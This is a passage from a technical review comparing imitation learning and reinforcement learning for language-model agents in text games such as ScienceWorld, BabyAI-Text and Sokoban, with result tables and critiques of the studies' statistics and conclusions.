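Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, tested what a good clone gains from acting in the environment. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,483 expert recordings to which GPT-4 had added written reasoning. The clone then attempted the training tasks itself. Where its score differed from the expert's, they paired the two attempts and used direct preference optimisation, this time to train the clone to favour the better attempt, usually the expert's. They ran this cycle twice.

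| Agent | Average score, familiar variations | Average score, unfamiliar variations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Clone | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| Clone, then online RL with PPO | 59.4 | 51.7 |
| Clone trained further on its own successes | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| Clone trained to prefer the expert's attempts to its own failures | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted with one example | 64.8 | 64.4 |

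Cloning accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Learning from failures added 12 points on unfamiliar variations, and two other base models gained 10 and 11 points. This is good evidence that training a clone on its own mistakes can help it generalise. Online RL made the clone slightly worse, and training on its own successes added little, so not every form of interaction helped. Because the training methods also differ, the table does not prove that failures are more instructive than successes. The share of unfamiliar tasks completed rose less than the average score, from 73.5 to 78.2 per cent, and a third round of the cycle made performance worse.

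The setting was easier than in 2022. Agents could teleport, all containers were already open, and Song and colleagues left out the two groups of tasks with the longest solutions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly use RL after cloning instead of in its place, because cloning provides the early successes that RL needs. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) compares training Qwen3-4B with and without cloning before group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that scores several attempts at the same task against one another. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, the model scored 7.0 after 100 steps of RL alone, and 63.6 after 40 steps of cloning on selected recordings followed by 60 steps of RL.

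*TREK* (2026) reports a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. RL alone brought the model's success rate to 12.5 per cent, and adding checked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, raised it to 26.7 per cent. When Qwen2.5-7B instead produced the solutions itself, with extra information in its prompt, its success rate reached 23.4 per cent.

RL can also produce larger gains when the agent explores more effectively. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a memory and learns online. Across 19 ScienceWorld tasks, it improved more than twice as much as an agent trained with ordinary GRPO, and on seven tasks it went from a negative score to the maximum of 100. On its own selection of test tasks, *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* (2026) reports an average score of 66.9 for cloning followed by GRPO.

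Prompted models no longer need the help that both agents had in 2022. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on all 30 ScienceWorld tasks with a short general prompt, no list of valid actions and a limit of 100 steps. Modern models do well on the group of artificial games that includes ScienceWorld, but even the best get less than 25 per cent of the points in text adventures written for people. These results do not show that text alone is enough, because developers now often train such models with RL in other interactive environments.

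Scores from different studies cannot all be ranked together. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) excludes some earlier methods from its comparison because their test procedures differ too much. Some studies still list the available actions in the model's prompt, as *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) does, and Cui and colleagues argue that this inflates scores.

### The part played by weak base models

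Weak base models probably explain little of the 2022 gap between the DRRN and the large clone. A smaller model from the same family closed the gap, and training on science questions had improved that model's score by only 0.02. Lin and colleagues saw only marginal gains from larger versions of their clone. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a cloned Llama-2-13B scored less than 5 points above the 7-billion-parameter version on unfamiliar variations. Mistral-7B, which they describe as the stronger base model, scored slightly below both. The large clone's training settings are a more likely cause of the gap.

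The base model matters more for what an agent can do without training in the simulator. Llama-2-7B scored 3 on unfamiliar variations before behavioral cloning, while GPT-4 scored 64, about the same as the best trained agent in that study. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 comparison changing only the base model to a newer one, so we can't say exactly how much the base model contributes.

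## The GLAM experiments: reinforcement learning and cloning in a text gridworld

The two agents in the main ScienceWorld comparison differed in architecture, amount of practice and access to the list of valid actions. Carta and colleagues ran a more controlled test in BabyAI-Text, where they compared learning by acting with learning by imitation (cloning) in the same language model, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5. They called the interactive method GLAM, short for Grounded Language Models. Most of their experiments examine what GLAM learns and how far that learning transfers, but the small comparison with cloning bears most directly on whether a model has to act.

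### How the agent chooses and learns

BabyAI-Text places the agent at a random spot in a room of 8 by 8 tiles. The agent receives a description only of the 6 by 6 tiles in front of it, so a turn brings some objects into view and hides others. The room also holds eight distractors, objects that have nothing to do with the task but can block the way. In the main experiment, each attempt was one of five kinds of task:

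- going to an object
- picking up an object
- putting one object next to another
- picking up one object and going to another, in an order given by "then" or "after"
- unlocking a door, which requires the key of the same colour

To choose among the six commands, GLAM adds up the log-probabilities of each command's tokens to get a score $s(a)$, and a softmax function turns the scores into a policy:

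$$\pi_\theta(a\mid \text{prompt})=\frac{e^{s(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{s(a')}}.$$

The result is the same as rescaling the products of the token probabilities. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a green ball three steps forward:

| Command | Token probabilities | Product | Score $s(a)$ | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go forward | 0.04 × 0.50 | 0.020 | −3.91 | 40% |
| turn left | 0.03 × 0.40 | 0.012 | −4.42 | 24% |
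| turn right | 0.03 × 0.30 | 0.009 | −4.71 | 18% |
| pick up | 0.01 × 0.60 | 0.006 | −5.12 | 12% |
| drop | 0.002 | 0.002 | −6.21 | 4% |
| toggle | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 2% |

The agent picks its command at random, using the probabilities in the last column. It would go forward 40 per cent of the time and try the other commands the rest of the time, which would let it learn what they do.

Carta and colleagues give a different rule in an appendix to the conference version. The actual products are tiny, often below one in a billion, and this rule divides each product by the largest before applying the softmax, without taking logarithms. The best command then gets a weight of $e\approx 2.72$ and every other command gets at least 1, so the best of six commands could never have a probability above $e/(e+5)$, or 35 per cent. The agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time on the simplest task, which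 is hard to reconcile with that limit, so the printed rule is probably a mistake. *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the method from the same group, uses the logarithms.

The baseline for RL comes from the value head, a small network that Carta and colleagues attach to the model's decoder. It reads the model's representation of the prompt and estimates the discounted reward still to come. The difference between what followed a move and this estimate is the move's advantage, $A_t$. PPO then maximises

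$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid\text{prompt})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the move and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose that the agent went forward when that command had a probability of 0.40, and that this turned out better than expected. Making the command more likely improves the objective until its probability reaches 0.48. After that, this move gives no reason to raise it further until the agent has collected new moves. The agent collects 1,280 moves before each update, 40 from each of 32 rooms running in parallel, and goes over them four times.

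This takes a lot of computation because the model has to process the prompt once for every command. With 32 rooms and six commands, each step takes 192 evaluations. The experiments used almost 19,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and Carta and colleagues say this is why they used one environment and fairly small models.

### What Flan-T5 brought from text

The GLAM agent, trained on the mixture of tasks, reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps and 0.9 after about 600,000. Carta and colleagues gave the same training to a network with Flan-T5's architecture, but with random weights in every layer except the one that encodes single tokens, and a new output layer with one output per command. After 1.5 million steps, its success rate was still below 0.2, as was that of the DRRN, the small network that had outscored the large clone in ScienceWorld. Picking commands at random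 gives a success rate of 0.15, so both had learned almost nothing. Another agent, which received the room as a grid of numbers instead of sentences, almost reached 0.4.

All these agents acted and received rewards, so interaction cannot explain why only Flan-T5 did well. The main cause must be what it had learned from text. Yet before training in the environment, Flan-T5 succeeded only 11 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In this experiment, what it had learned from text let it learn quickly from acting but was not enough by itself.

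Carta and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the six commands on eleven test prompts, starting with the untrained model. When the goal was to go somewhere, the untrained model already favoured the three movement commands, and when the goal was to pick something up, it also favoured "pick up". On the prompt where the agent has turned away from the green ball, the model strongly preferred a wrong command at first, but fewer than 100 updates, or 128,000 moves, corrected this. Adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" slowed the other agents down but had no effect on Flan-T5, because of its head start from text. A version with 80 million parameters learned much more slowly, so the benefit depends on the model's size.

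The reported average success rate of 89 per cent makes the agent look better than it was. By the end of training, it had mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it succeeded on only 23 per cent of the tasks with "then" or "after" and could not reliably unlock doors. If all five kinds of task counted equally, 23 per cent on one of them would limit the average to about 85 per cent, even with perfect results on the other four. Carta and colleagues explain that the agent completes easy tasks sooner, so these make up more of the attempts they count.

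The agent also remained unreliable on some of the geometry. In one test prompt, it carries a blue ball and has to put it next to a red box two steps ahead, so it should drop the ball on the tile in between. At the end of training, the agent still gave "go forward" and "drop" almost the same probability.

### New names for objects and actions

Carta and colleagues next changed the words in the environment without training the agent further. They replaced the names of objects and colours with other English words ("key" became "chair") or invented ones ("red ball" became "faze xolo"). In another test, they replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" and "take" for "pick up". They also translated the task of going to an object into French, in whole or in part.

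| Test | GLAM agent | Flan-T5 before training | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, original words | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Other English nouns | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Invented nouns and colours | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| New task: pick up one object, then another | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Going to an object, original words | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
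| Same task, only the commands in French | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Same task, everything in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

These figures come from the appendix and do not always agree with the main text. In the main text, Carta and colleagues write that invented names lowered the success rate by 13 per cent, but the appendix table shows a drop of one percentage point. They also put the untrained model at 0.07 on the new task, compared with 0.02 in the appendix. More seriously, the trained agent did no better than random choice when given synonyms, yet they conclude that grounding some words also improves the grounding of their synonyms, because the trained agent scored higher than the untrained one. They draw a similar conclusion from the French commands, even though the trained agent did worse with them than both the untrained model and random choice.

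The test with invented names is good evidence that the agent could use phrases about position whatever the object was called. The agent only had to find the words of the goal in the observation and act on the phrase that followed them, such as "3 steps forward", so it didn't need to know what a xolo is.

The results with synonyms show how narrowly the agent had learned to use commands. The prompt listed the available commands, so the agent could read that "move ahead" was now an option. Carta and colleagues had also asked Flan-T5 whether each pair of commands was synonymous and kept only the pairs it accepted. The model could therefore identify "move ahead" as a synonym for "go forward", but the trained agent did not use that knowledge when acting.

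Part of the failure may come from the scoring method. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding up log-probabilities favours short commands, because every further token lowers the score. If a model gives each word of "pick up the tomato" a probability of 0.5 and each word of "serve the dish" a probability of 0.45, the products are 0.063 and 0.091, so the second command scores higher although each of its words is less likely. Tan and colleagues correct this by dividing the score by the number of words.

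In BabyAI-Text, the synonyms for the three commands that don't move the agent were single words ("take", "release" and "switch"), while those for the movement commands still had two words each. With these synonyms, the untrained model's score fell from 0.11 to 0.02, far below random choice, which suggests that something made it favour a useless command. Command length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When only the commands were in French, the untrained model scored 0.26, close to random choice, even though the French movement commands have three words each and the others have one.

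Under the 2023 definition, the agent was functionally grounded in BabyAI-Text, at least for the tasks it had mastered, because its processing of the environment's own words let it control what happened there. That grounding did not extend to other words with the same meaning, as a person's understanding of "forward" would. The agent could be defended on this point, since nothing in its experience showed what "move ahead" does. But the experiment in which a model learned to use "turn left" for turning right suggests that training attaches effects to particular strings of text, and that their English meaning mostly provides a first guess.

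### The cloning comparison

For the comparison with behavioural cloning, Carta and colleagues used only the task of going to an object. They trained one Flan-T5 by RL for 400,000 steps and cloned two others from 400,000 recorded steps each. One clone learned from a hand-written program, the BabyAI bot, which always succeeds. The other learned from the RL agent after it had finished training. Carta and colleagues give 99 per cent confidence intervals:

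| | RL agent | Clone of the bot | Clone of the RL agent | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.30 ± 0.05 |
| Invented words | 0.74 ± 0.004 | 0.63 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.30 ± 0.05 |

The RL agent did best in both conditions, but the clones achieved most of the same improvement. Flan-T5 succeeded 27 per cent of the time on this task before training. RL raised that by 55 percentage points, training on the bot's recordings by 46, and training on the RL agent's recordings by 42. Carta and colleagues conclude that GLAM "drastically" improves performance compared with several alternatives, including supervised fine-tuning. That is a fair description of the gain over the untrained model, but the 9-point advantage over the better clone is more modest.

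The confidence intervals are less reliable than they look. In the other transfer tests, Carta and colleagues trained each agent twice, from different random starting points called seeds, and tested each version on 1,000 attempts. They calculate the interval as

$$\hat p \pm 2.58\,\frac{\hat\tau}{\sqrt{s}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the average success rate, $s$ is the number of seeds and $\hat\tau$ is the standard deviation between them. The factor 2.58 is right when there are many seeds. With two, the standard correction for small samples, Student's t-distribution, would replace it with about 64 and make the intervals 25 times as wide.

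If the cloning comparison also used two seeds, the individual scores can be recovered from the reported intervals, because the formula makes the ± value 1.29 times the difference between the two runs. The RL agents must then have scored about 0.81 and 0.83, the clones of the bot 0.70 and 0.76, and the clones of the RL agent 0.66 and 0.72. Both RL runs beat all four clones, so a real advantage on this task is plausible. With invented words, the RL agents scored 0.74 ± 0.004 and the clones of the RL agent about 0.67 and 0.73, a difference that could easily be chance. The ±0.004 interval is that narrow mostly by luck, since testing on 1,000 attempts already produces random errors of more than a percentage point.

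Carta and colleagues stress that invented words hurt the RL agent less than the clone of the bot, but the drops were 8 and 10 points, too similar to support a conclusion from so few runs. The clone of the RL agent showed no drop. It never acted during its training, so its robustness to invented words must have come from pre-training or from the recordings. The result is small, but it suggests that a model can acquire this robustness without acting itself, although another agent had to act to produce the recordings.

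Several things could explain why the clones fell short. The bot's recordings contain no recoveries from mistakes, the same gap that hurt the clones in Ross and colleagues' video games. The bot might also use information the model lacks. For instance, if the bot remembers objects it saw many steps ago, a model that sees only the last three observations cannot always copy it.

The second clone scored 0.69, while its teacher, the RL agent, scored 0.82. Neither hidden information nor a lack of capacity can explain this gap, because the teacher was also a Flan-T5 and chose its commands from exactly the same kind of prompt, so the clone could in principle have matched it perfectly. The remaining explanations are too little data or an unsuitable training procedure, and either could also have lowered the other clone's score.

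There are reasons to doubt the cloning procedure. The clones saw each recorded step once, whereas RL went over each batch of moves four times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 500 times as high for cloning as for RL. Carta and colleagues took it from Flan-T5's original training and report no other value. The RL agent's settings also came from earlier work, so neither method was tuned for this comparison, but a single untuned run of each is weak evidence about the methods in general. The recordings also included the RL agent's failures and unlucky random moves, which Carta and colleagues recognise could harm a clone. They could have removed the failed attempts before training.

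Carta and colleagues also don't report how the clones did on the tests with synonyms for the commands and with French, which the GLAM agent had failed. We therefore don't know whether learning by acting makes a model more or less dependent on the exact words of its training than learning by imitation does.

### Dependence on the wording of the prompt

The same researchers and others later found a similar dependence on the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) wrote four prompts containing the same information. The first listed the commands, the goal, the observation and the agent's inventory on separate lines. The second changed the order, the third marked each part with tags, and the fourth put everything into prose. The researchers trained agents for 500,000 steps with five seeds in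 BabyAI-Text and in TWC-Medium, a text game about tidying a house.

An agent trained on the first version of the prompt usually did well on it and much worse on others. For some models, changing the version lowered the success rate by more than 30 percentage points. The 780-million-parameter Flan-T5's average success rate in BabyAI-Text across all four versions was 41 per cent before training, 63 per cent after RL on the first version alone and 85 per cent after RL on all four. Larger models had the same problem. After training on the first version in the tidying game, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 0.90 on that version and between 0.72 and 0.79 on the others. In one case, a Flan-T5 agent that received the tagged prompt alternated between two actions four times before continuing with the task.

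Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction. In the tidying game, Flan-T5's representations of different situations had a similarity of 0.998 when the prompt version was the same. Its representations of the same situation in different prompt versions had an average similarity of 0.47. RL changed these figures by about 0.01 at most, even when training used all four versions. The model had learned to act in the game, but its representations still reflected the layout of the prompt more than the state of the room.

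Their remedy adds a second objective to RL. Let $z_i(x)$ be the representation of situation $x$ in version $i$ of the prompt. In outline, training reduces

$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert z_i(x)-z_j(x)\rVert^2-\lVert z_i(x)-z_i(x')\rVert^2+1\big),$$

which is large if the same situation looks different in two versions while two different situations, $x$ and $x'$, look alike in one. This pulls together the representations of prompts that mean the same. The agent acts only on the first version, and the other versions are rewritings of situations it has already met. Nevertheless, Flan-T5's average in BabyAI-Text rose to 82 per cent, nearly as high as with RL on all four. In the tidying game, it also coped better with a fifth version that neither method had used in training, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.80.

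The added objective also improved the model's answers to questions about such tasks. Aissi and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions about household activities, such as which object goes with washing clothes, and had it count objects in a described sequence of actions.

| Training in the tidying game | Household questions | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 9% |
| RL on one version of the prompt | 49% | 13% |
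| RL on four versions | 50% | 25% |
| RL on one version, with the added objective | 63% | 52% |

Aissi and colleagues call the effect of ordinary RL superficial. Their results support this for knowledge that the model can express in answers. The word is too strong for acting, because RL raised the success rate a lot, even on average over versions of the prompt that the agent had not practised. More importantly, the agent did not need more interaction. It had already experienced the consequences of its actions, and it improved when training also showed it which descriptions were equivalent, which a trainer can do with text alone. Aissi and colleagues did not train any clones, so the problem may be just as common in imitation.

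### Later agents

In BabyAI-Text, knowing English helps an agent with little beyond directions and the names of commands. Tan and colleagues criticised this choice of environment and developed TWOSOME, a method similar to GLAM, for richer tasks. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, and in VirtualHome, a simulated household. One of their examples illustrates functional grounding. An untrained model that has to make a salad may keep trying to put lettuce on a cutting board that already holds a tomato. The model knows the words and the recipe, and the action would be sensible in an ordinary kitchen, but it doesn't know that each board in this game holds only one item.

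TWOSOME leaves the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA unchanged and trains about 4.2 million additional ones, which users can add or remove for different environments. Tan and colleagues report that it learned faster and performed better than ordinary PPO from a random start, and that it outperformed the same model without training. It transferred well to eight tasks it had not practised and lost little of its general language ability. But every agent in the comparison either learned by RL or received no training, so the results don't show how well LLaMA would have learned the one-item rule from recordings of a competent cook.

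A GLAM agent learns from each batch of moves and then discards it, while a SAC-GLAM agent stores its moves and can learn from them again. SAC-GLAM also relabels failed attempts with goals that the agent did achieve. For example, if an agent was supposed to grow a mouse but only picked up some food, the attempt can still serve as a successful example of picking up food. In the environment used by Gaven and colleagues, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, and these descriptions become the new goals for the stored attempts.

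They tested the method on 8,470 tasks, nearly all of which required two achievements in a given order. In runs of 400,000 steps with four seeds, it learned more per step than GLAM with PPO, and relabelling widened the lead. The method took longer to run than GLAM with PPO when it didn't use relabelling, and about as long when it did. The agent still learned from its own attempts, but an earlier version of it had made many of them, so learning by acting does not require strictly on-policy data.

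Such agents could also decide what to practise. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have the agent predict its own chance of success, $C_t(g)$, for each goal $g$. It compares this with the prediction it would have made $N$ updates earlier:

$$\text{learning progress}(g)=\big|C_t(g)-C_{t-N}(g)\big|.$$

If the chance of success at a goal has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, its learning progress is 0.4, so the agent practises it often. Learning progress is near zero both for goals the agent has mastered and for those it cannot yet reach. If the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.5, learning progress is 0.3, and the agent returns to a skill it is forgetting. Because a language model predicts the chance of success from the wording of the goal, success at one goal also changes the prediction for similar ones.

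Gaven and colleagues built a text environment called Little-Zoo because BabyAI-Text does not test whether an agent can generalise with common sense. MAGELLAN let the agent master all the goals in Little-Zoo, which earlier methods did only if an expert first sorted the goals into groups. This is the clearest evidence in this line of work that freedom to experiment helps, since the agents being compared all acted in the environment and differed in how they chose their goals. The experiment did not include an agent that learned from a record of MAGELLAN's practice, which would show whether the learner has to choose its own goals.

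*WorldLLM* (2025) applies curiosity to prediction, with the aim of improving a language model's world model by having it form theories.

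## Later comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Carta and colleagues compared cloning with RL in only one small model and on one simple task. Researchers have since compared the two in larger models, where cloning is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. RL improved its performance under the new rules, and SFT made it worse. Three later studies found that SFT can match RL if the data or the length of training changes, although much of their data came from models already trained with RL.

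### Playing cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images. They began with a short round of SFT, because without it the model's answers rambled and RL did not improve it. They then trained the resulting model further with either SFT on expert answers or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

In one task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a king, a nine and two aces can be solved in the test with 13 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 24, but a model that still counts the king as 10 gets 21.

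In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a simulation of real streets. During training, its turning commands were compass directions, such as "north" or "southeast". In the test, it had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" instead. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

| Score under the new rules | Starting model | After more RL | After more SFT |
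|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores measure solved hands, while the navigation scores measure individual steps where the model chose the expert's action. Completing a whole route is much harder than getting one step right. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8 per cent of steps right would complete a ten-step route 43 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model. In the version with images, models trained with either method completed at most 1 per cent of routes under the new rules.

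Navigation is a closer test of functional grounding than the card game, where changing the king's value changes a sum but words don't move anything. In V-IRL, a command turns the agent, and the effect of "left" depends on where the agent is facing. An agent facing north turns west, while one facing east turns north. Commands in BabyAI-Text depend on the agent's direction in the same way.

The test may require less than this suggests. One sample instruction reads "First, turn left to face east", which gives both the relative and the compass direction. If the test routes use the same wording, the model only needs to pick a different word from the sentence, without working out any angles. In that case, a score of 1.3 per cent mostly means that the model kept using the old commands after the prompt had replaced them.

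RL in V-IRL also involved less interaction than one would expect from RL. The model earned a point for the expert's action and lost one for any other, and it moved on only after a correct action, so it never saw where a wrong turn leads. Its advantage over SFT must have come from something else, such as practising on its own answers or receiving a score for them.

Feedback did matter in the card game, where a checking program flagged wrong equations and the model could try again. RL with a single try per hand raised the score under the new rules by only 0.48 percentage points, compared with 2.15 points for three tries and 5.99 for ten. The SFT model had learned only from correct first answers, so it had no practice in revising. To test whether this explained its drop in performance under the new rules, Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and the checker's messages to the SFT data. Performance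 still fell, and they concluded that the problem was SFT itself, not the data.

They also varied what the model saw while keeping the rules fixed. They trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. The starting model succeeded on 3 routes (16.7 per cent), the RL model on 14 (77.8 per cent) and the SFT model on 2 (11.1 per cent). RL's gain is large even for such a small test, but SFT's decline is only one route.

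### New words in every example

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, changed the prompts rather than adding failed attempts to the data. Besides GeneralPoints, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. A search program solved puzzles with one box on a 6 by 6 grid, producing 3,981 training examples, each pairing a situation with the right move. The commands in these examples were always "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right". In the tests, the prompt replaced these words with numbers, letters or assorted symbols.

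After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 per cent of puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version in which the prompt specified numbers as commands but the game accepted only the old words. The model solved 93 per cent of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the definitions in its prompt. Earlier in training, it had mostly used the commands that the prompt allowed, but it later stopped. Since every training prompt defined the commands in the same way, the model could ignore the definitions and still give correct answers.

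To fix this, the researchers picked four random words for each training example and stated in the prompt which move each word stood for. Separately, they added worked reasoning to the examples. The table gives the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | Original words | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
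| SFT on moves | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied words | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied words | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

The second row is the most relevant to functional grounding. This model never acted during training, and its examples came from a search program rather than from a model that had learned by trial and error. It still learned to work out what a command does from a definition and use that information to move boxes. The GLAM agent had learned by acting, but it failed when "move ahead" replaced "go forward". Its test was harder in one respect, because its prompt listed the new commands without defining them, but its training had also never varied the words. Aissi and colleagues' RL agents similarly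 depended on the layout of their prompts. Training on a single fixed prompt seems to cause this problem in both supervised fine-tuning and RL.

Varied words did not help with harder puzzles, but worked reasoning did, at least when there were two boxes. Lin and colleagues obtained the reasoning from Qwen3-8B after training it on the same tasks by RL, sampling 16 answers to each question and keeping the correct ones. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites several other studies in which models trained without such reasoning generalised poorly.

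Lin and colleagues' comparison with RL is uneven. They list no RL run with varied words, so the fairest match for RL is SFT with reasoning and the original words. In that comparison, SFT does better on all three kinds of harder puzzle, but the results with renamed commands are mixed. The RL was also rather weak. In Sokoban, it rewarded matching the expert's move rather than solving the puzzle, so an equally good move could score lower. With Llama-3.1-8B, the RL agent solved only 43 per cent of puzzles even with the original words. Lin and colleagues also chose the version of each model that did best on average across these same tests, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

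### Length of training, quality of data and strength of the model

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that asking whether SFT generalises is too vague without stating the conditions. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. They then tested the models on other subjects.

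After one pass through the data, Ren and colleagues' results matched the earlier pessimistic ones, with mathematics improving a lot while other abilities improved little or declined. Over eight passes, many of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Researchers who stop training during the dip will therefore conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. The model's answers became very long during the dip and shortened as the scores recovered. Ren and colleagues think that a model first imitates the length of the solutions it is trained on and only later learns to use the reasoning in them.

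The content of the examples mattered as much. These are percentage scores for Qwen3-14B after eight passes through different data:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same problems, final solution only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
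| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown is a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, much like GeneralPoints. It involves almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, yet training on it nearly tripled the score in competition mathematics. The model probably carried over a procedure of trying something, checking it and going back. Chu and colleagues had trained on GeneralPoints without long reasoning and saw performance fall when the value of a king changed.

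The same data helped weaker models much less. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the full mathematics set. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, improved broadly, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained almost nothing or got worse. Size alone does not explain the difference, since training on Countdown barely improved InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that had started out weaker, at mathematics.

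Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the 14-billion-parameter model, with the same problems and number of updates as for SFT. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results for general abilities were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

### Giving both methods the same number of attempts

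RL usually trains on far more text than SFT does, because the model attempts each problem several times, whereas an SFT dataset may contain only one solution to each. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and tested it on twelve sets of questions from other fields, such as science, planning and flight booking. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

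For SFT, they collected solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B they had just trained by RL. They began with one correct solution per problem. They then used 39,623 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, and finally added 98,641 failed attempts to match RL's total of about 138,000 attempts.

| Source of the attempts | One correct attempt per problem | About 138,000 attempts |
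|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% Qwen2.5-7B after RL, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

When SFT used the full number of attempts from the RL-trained model, it equalled RL. The mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but this is weak evidence that SFT can surpass RL. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference is about the size of its own standard error, and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL.

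Quantity alone did not achieve this, since SFT was still seven points behind with 138,000 attempts from the stronger model. Part of that gap may have little to do with reasoning. With one attempt per problem, SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, where guessing should score about 10. The most likely explanation is that the model gave answers in a form the scoring program could not read. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about three quarters of the five-point gap between RL and SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions in the smaller dataset. As in Sokoban, formatting errors can be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

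Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more attempts to the variety of methods in them. They had another model label the methods in each solution, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods. The number that occurred at least a hundred times in the RL-trained model's data rose from 101 with one attempt per problem to 132 with eight. When the researchers removed solutions that used rare methods, the SFT model solved fewer questions in other subjects with those methods. On MMLU-Pro, the number fell from 108 to 40. They also showed that the extra computation was not the main cause of the benefit. Three passes through the correct attempts took nearly as much computation as one pass through the full set but led to lower scores in general reasoning.

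This fits poorly with a result from Ren and colleagues, who found that eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000. They used very long solutions, which a model may need to see several times to learn anything useful.

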